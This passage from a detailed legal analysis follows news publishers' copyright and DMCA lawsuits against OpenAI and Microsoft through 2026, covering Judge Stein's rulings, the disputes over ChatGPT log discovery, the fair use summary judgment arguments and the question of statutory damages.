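Rakoff never mentioned McMahon's ruling, an omission that ChatGPT Is Eating the World found odd. The two results may differ because McMahon dismissed Raw Story's original complaint, while Rakoff ruled on an amended complaint from The Intercept that had far more detail.

That explanation does not work for damages, where the judges disagreed about the law. Rakoff's reasoning about property did not depend on the page counts, the Dragnet tests or the passages from ChatGPT, and it would have given Raw Story standing on its original complaint. Raw Story Media and AlterNet Media also asked McMahon to accept an amended complaint that they described as "largely identical" to The Intercept's. It listed even more pages in WebText: 33,598 from Raw Story and 23,183 from AlterNet. She refused it six weeks after Rakoff published his opinion.

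The complaints may have mattered more to the request for an injunction. The Intercept's three passages might have made McMahon take the risk of plagiarism more seriously, although the publication's own data scientist had produced them and they did not show that any member of the public had received one.

The added detail also helped The Intercept after Rakoff had dealt with standing. He had thought its first complaint too vague, and he relied on the three passages when he found that OpenAI had reason to expect infringement. If he had also been assigned Raw Story's case, he would probably have found standing and then told the outlets to amend their complaint with more facts.

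## The Daily News and Tribune papers: ruled on together with the Times

On 30 April 2024, eight daily newspapers sued OpenAI and Microsoft in federal court in Manhattan: the New York Daily News, Chicago Tribune, Orlando Sentinel, South Florida Sun Sentinel, San Jose Mercury News, Denver Post, Orange County Register and St. Paul Pioneer Press. Alden Global Capital owns all of them. Frank Pine, executive editor of MediaNews Group and Tribune Publishing, accused the companies of "stealing our work to build their own businesses at our expense", OPB reported.

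The papers made the same claims as the Times and added one under New York trademark law. Their main claim was direct infringement, meaning that OpenAI and Microsoft had themselves copied the articles. Raw Story, AlterNet and The Intercept could not bring that claim without registering their work. Four of the Alden papers alone held more than 40,000 copyright registrations.

Direct infringement is also simpler to prove than CMI removal. A publisher has to show that it owns the copyright and that the defendant copied the work, but not that the defendant meant to do anything wrong. OpenAI's main defense is fair use, which usually depends on evidence that a court does not yet have when it considers a motion to dismiss. OpenAI therefore did not ask the judge to dismiss the core of the infringement claims, so the papers' case would continue however he ruled on the CMI claims.

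### Stein's ruling of April 2025

Judge Sidney Stein ruled on the Daily News suit together with those of the Times and the Center for Investigative Reporting (CIR). His opinion of 4 April 2025, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation*, had these results:

| Claim | The Times | Daily News papers | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct infringement | Proceeded | Proceeded | Proceeded, except over summaries |
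| Contributory infringement | Proceeded | Proceeded | Proceeded |
| CMI removal, against OpenAI | Dismissed | Proceeded | Proceeded |
| CMI removal, against Microsoft | Dismissed | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| Distribution without CMI, against both companies | Dismissed | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| Unfair competition | Dismissed permanently | Dismissed permanently | Not claimed |
| Trademark dilution | Not challenged | Proceeded | Not claimed |

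Judge Stein ruled that all three plaintiffs had standing to bring their DMCA claims. OpenAI argued, as it had before Judge McMahon, that articles stripped of their copyright management information harm nobody when they sit in a private training set. Stein followed Judge Rakoff's view that removing this information injures an author's property much as infringement does, and he distinguished TransUnion on the same grounds.

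OpenAI also argued that the publishers would have lost the same subscription and licensing revenue even if their bylines had stayed in the training data. Judge Jacobs later made a similar point in his Raw Story dissent. Stein considered the argument irrelevant because, according to the publishers, removing the CMI let ChatGPT give readers their articles while hiding the infringement, so readers had less reason to subscribe or to hesitate about using the chatbot. Stein's reasoning here assumes that ChatGPT gives readers the articles, which OpenAI now says almost never happens.

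### Why the Times lost its removal claim

The Times had standing, but it had not explained how OpenAI removed its CMI. It reasoned that because ChatGPT had reproduced passages without bylines, OpenAI must have taken the bylines out before training. Stein pointed out that the passages were only excerpts, so the bylines could have been in the training data without appearing in the answers. The Times also alleged that OpenAI's training process removed CMI "by design", but it gave no details.

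The Daily News papers, like The Intercept, alleged that OpenAI had removed CMI by using the extractors Dragnet and Newspaper. CIR described the extractors at greater length, but the papers' short account was enough. Stein inferred that the removal was intentional from the complaints' allegations that the extractors were designed to discard CMI or were publicly known to do so. All three publishers were suing over the same training process, so the Times had lost because of how it drafted its complaint.

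Stein was also more receptive than Rakoff to the theory that OpenAI was hiding its own infringement. Relying on Mango v. BuzzFeed, he found it plausible that OpenAI had reason to know the removal would conceal its copying. He also accepted that the removal could help ChatGPT's users infringe.

The Times could fix the problem because Stein had dismissed its claim without prejudice. Less than two weeks later, the Times asked to add the same allegations the Daily News papers and CIR had made, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times seeks leave to file 2d Amended Complaint v. OpenAI* (2025). By September 2026, the Times and the Alden papers were in the same position on the removal claim, with OpenAI asking Stein to reject the Times's claim along with the others.

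### The other claims

For their distribution claims under section 1202(b)(3), the Times and the Daily News papers relied on ChatGPT's answers to users. Stein was unsure whether showing text on a screen counts as distributing it, but he did not have to decide. He held that the law covers only whole or nearly whole copies of a work, reasoning that otherwise anyone who posted a long quotation without the byline could be liable under the DMCA. The publishers' examples were excerpts, often out of order and sometimes the product of several prompts, and nearly all of those in the Times's main exhibit broke off mid-sentence.

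CIR argued instead that OpenAI and Microsoft had passed each other articles stripped of CMI. Stein, like Rakoff, found no facts to support this, and he read Satya Nadella's remark about having "the data" the same way Rakoff had. None of the three plaintiffs had described Microsoft removing CMI, either. Microsoft remained a defendant because of the infringement claims.

OpenAI tried to shorten the period that the Times and Daily News infringement claims covered. It argued that the publishers had waited more than three years to sue over training sets from 2019 and 2020, and cited a November 2020 Times article that described OpenAI training a model on nearly a trillion words from the internet. Stein held that the article did not show that the Times knew OpenAI had copied the newspaper's work. He wrote that copyright owners have no general duty to police the internet. OpenAI can raise the issue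 again if it finds evidence that the publishers knew about the copying earlier.

CIR lost the part of its infringement claim that concerned ChatGPT's summaries of its articles. The summaries were mostly bullet points that restated facts in different words, and copyright does not protect facts. OpenAI now cites that ruling against all the news plaintiffs.

The unfair competition claims failed because federal copyright law overrides most state claims about copying. An exception for "hot news" covers competitors that sell a publisher's fresh reporting as their own. It did not apply here because the publishers' prompts had often named the article they wanted, and ChatGPT generally repeated the title in its answer.

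Four of the Alden papers did better with a claim that the chatbots had damaged their names by attributing inaccurate text to them. Federal law protects only famous trademarks from this kind of harm, and OpenAI argued that the papers had not shown theirs were famous. Stein disagreed, citing more than a century of publication, readers in all 50 states and 30 Pulitzer Prizes among the four.

The publishers had brought contributory infringement claims in case a court decided that ChatGPT's users, not the companies, were responsible for infringing answers. They agreed to drop these claims after the Supreme Court ruled in Cox Communications v. Sony Music, a case about an internet provider's responsibility for its customers' piracy. In August 2026 Stein dismissed the claims permanently, along with the Times and Daily News trademark claims, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein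 denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). He also refused to let the Times and the Alden papers add a new theory against Microsoft.

### The dispute over ChatGPT logs

The publishers wanted to search ChatGPT's past conversations to find out how often it reproduced their articles for ordinary users. The Times first asked for 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. That November, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the litigation, ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed.

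OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the publishers' claims. This raises a serious concern about users' privacy, but it is a weaker argument about relevance, because calculating how often ChatGPT reproduces articles requires counting the conversations in which it does not. OpenAI later used the full sample for that calculation.

Wang refused to reconsider her order, and Stein upheld it in January 2026. The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, a summary of Bloomberg Law's coverage, says he rejected OpenAI's objections to the order. OpenAI says it complied.

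In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to block the reproduction of protected text, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported. These logs could show what ChatGPT did without the filter.

The publishers asked for sanctions on 9 July 2026, accusing OpenAI of misrepresenting its ability to search its training data (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They also said that OpenAI had mischaracterised its store of searchable, already de-identified logs, which forced them and the court to accept the sample of 20 million logs. Steven Lieberman, a lawyer for the Daily News papers, said the misrepresentations had gone on for two years, according to The New York Times (2026), which is itself a plaintiff. The deposition behind the accusation is largely redacted, so outsiders cannot check much of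 it.

The motion was still pending in September, and the publishers did not seek an early ruling against OpenAI over ChatGPT's answers because they thought the court should deal with sanctions first, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

### The fair use arguments

On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and five groups of news plaintiffs asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on points where no important fact is in genuine dispute. The plaintiffs were the Times, the Daily News papers, CIR, The Intercept and Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and PCMag. Ziff Davis had sued in April 2025, and Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) notes that Stein let its CMI removal claim proceed that December. PPC Land reported that the Times has sued three AI companies and licenses its work to a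 fourth.

The five groups say OpenAI and Microsoft infringed 10.8 million works. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that training on them was fair use because it served the new purpose of learning patterns of language and facts to produce new text. OpenAI relies on Kadrey v. Meta and Bartz v. Anthropic, another suit by book authors. California judges in both cases called AI training highly transformative.

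It also argues that ChatGPT does not replace the articles. Its expert searched the 20 million conversations for the publishers' works and found 24 verbatim reproductions, or about one in every 830,000 conversations. The publishers' experts reported similar or lower rates. Across all 108 million logs, the two sides' opening expert reports identified 68 alleged reproductions. So the older logs did not show the much higher rate the publishers might have hoped for, though the experts may not all have counted the same way.

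These numbers are small, but OpenAI says that more than a billion people use its models each week. If each had one conversation a week and the 24-in-20-million rate still held, ChatGPT would reproduce some of the publishers' text about 1,200 times a week. Few readers would cancel a subscription because of that, particularly if the passages were short.

The publishers' experts tried to extract articles using more than 250 million prompts and some models not available to the public. They recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works and, on average, less than 4.4% of each of those works. OpenAI compares this with the 16% of a book that plaintiffs' experts recovered in Authors Guild v. Google, in which the Second Circuit ruled that Google's book search was fair use.

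The publishers' case does not depend on verbatim copying. In their reply of 23 October, they argue that OpenAI and Microsoft copied whole articles to deliver news to readers, the same purpose for which journalists write them. They say the companies' own experts conceded that the models did not need news articles to learn general skills, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). They also argue that the companies have the burden of proving that the copying did not harm the market.

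Both sides claim the evidence on that market favours them. OpenAI's economist found no effect of ChatGPT use on visits to the publishers' websites, and the Times has more revenue and subscribers than before ChatGPT launched. The publishers cite Microsoft's records showing that people clicked through to news sites less often from its Copilot chatbot than from ordinary Bing searches, but the figures are redacted. The Times's growth does not rule out harm, since it might have grown faster without ChatGPT. That growth is also weak evidence about the Alden papers, whose results are mostly redacted as well.

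The legal disagreement matters more than the traffic figures. OpenAI says that if readers get facts from ChatGPT instead of a newspaper, the lost business does not count, because nobody owns facts. The publishers rely on Judge Chhabria's suggestion in Kadrey that AI could damage the market for human work by flooding it with competing text, even if none of that text is copied. They calculate that OpenAI's technology could produce a million 500-word articles for about $6,800. Stein's ruling that the CIR summaries did not infringe helps OpenAI only partly, because he did not rule that copying articles to build a system that produces the summaries was fair.

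OpenAI argues separately that the publishers gave implied permission for Browse, the feature that lets ChatGPT read current web pages. It says they knew how to block its crawler but waited months to do so. The publishers reply that copyright owners do not have to opt out, and that they objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing.

### The government's position

Belanger wrote in March 2025 that OpenAI seemed to be looking to Trump for help with these lawsuits. Eighteen months later, the administration backed OpenAI's position on training in court. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), dated 1 September, argues that training on written works is fair use and that Stein should consider ChatGPT's answers separately. The department says that mandatory licences would favour the largest technology companies, which could afford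 them, and old media companies, which own the most text. It also rejects Chhabria's theory of market harm. It argues that under his theory, Joan Didion would have owed Ernest Hemingway money whenever she published, because as a teenager she had typed out his stories to learn how his sentences worked.

Separating training from answers makes sense for deciding whether a particular answer infringes, but the department does not apply the distinction consistently. It excludes the harm that ChatGPT's answers might do to publishers but counts their benefits, such as helping people write stories and songs, in favour of training. The publishers can fairly ask Stein to count both or neither. He does not have to follow the government's view.

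### Bylines and damages

OpenAI gives three reasons for rejecting the CMI claims. One, the argument that succeeded in Kadrey, is that the CMI claims also fail if the training was fair use.

OpenAI also denies intending to remove anything. A saved web page is mostly code, and OpenAI says its software was meant to extract readable text and left out some CMI as a side effect. Its best precedent is McGucken v. Shutterstock, a 2026 Second Circuit decision that binds Stein. Shutterstock had stripped embedded information from every uploaded image, mainly to avoid viruses and protect personal data, and the court ruled that this did not show the necessary intent. The publishers answer that OpenAI's extractors were designed to strip CMI.

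In 2025, Rakoff and Stein were willing to infer intent from what OpenAI would have known about the extractors. OpenAI now argues that knowing about a side effect is different from intending it, and that Congress chose the word "intentionally" after rejecting a draft that said "knowingly". If Stein agrees, the allegations that saved the Daily News claim in 2025 may not be enough to win it.

Finally, OpenAI says the missing bylines concealed nothing. Its expert concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of the 68 alleged reproductions. OpenAI adds that the publishers' experts did not test whether a model trained on articles with bylines would reproduce the bylines too. Without such a test, it is hard to know whether leaving the CMI in would have made any difference to readers.

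The Times and the Alden papers have a financial reason to keep pressing their DMCA claims, even though their infringement case is stronger. The two sides disagree about whether statutory damages for infringement apply to each article or to each newspaper issue. The Copyright Act treats all the parts of a compilation as one work. For an issue containing 100 articles, the minimum would be $75,000 if damages apply to each article and $750 if they apply to the issue. Registering whole issues saved the newspapers money, but it could greatly reduce what they recover for infringement. DMCA damages do not depend on how the newspapers registered their work.

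In September, Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reported that Stein was likely to rule within months and that any trial could take place in 2027. On 2 November, the publishers were still waiting for his decision, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).
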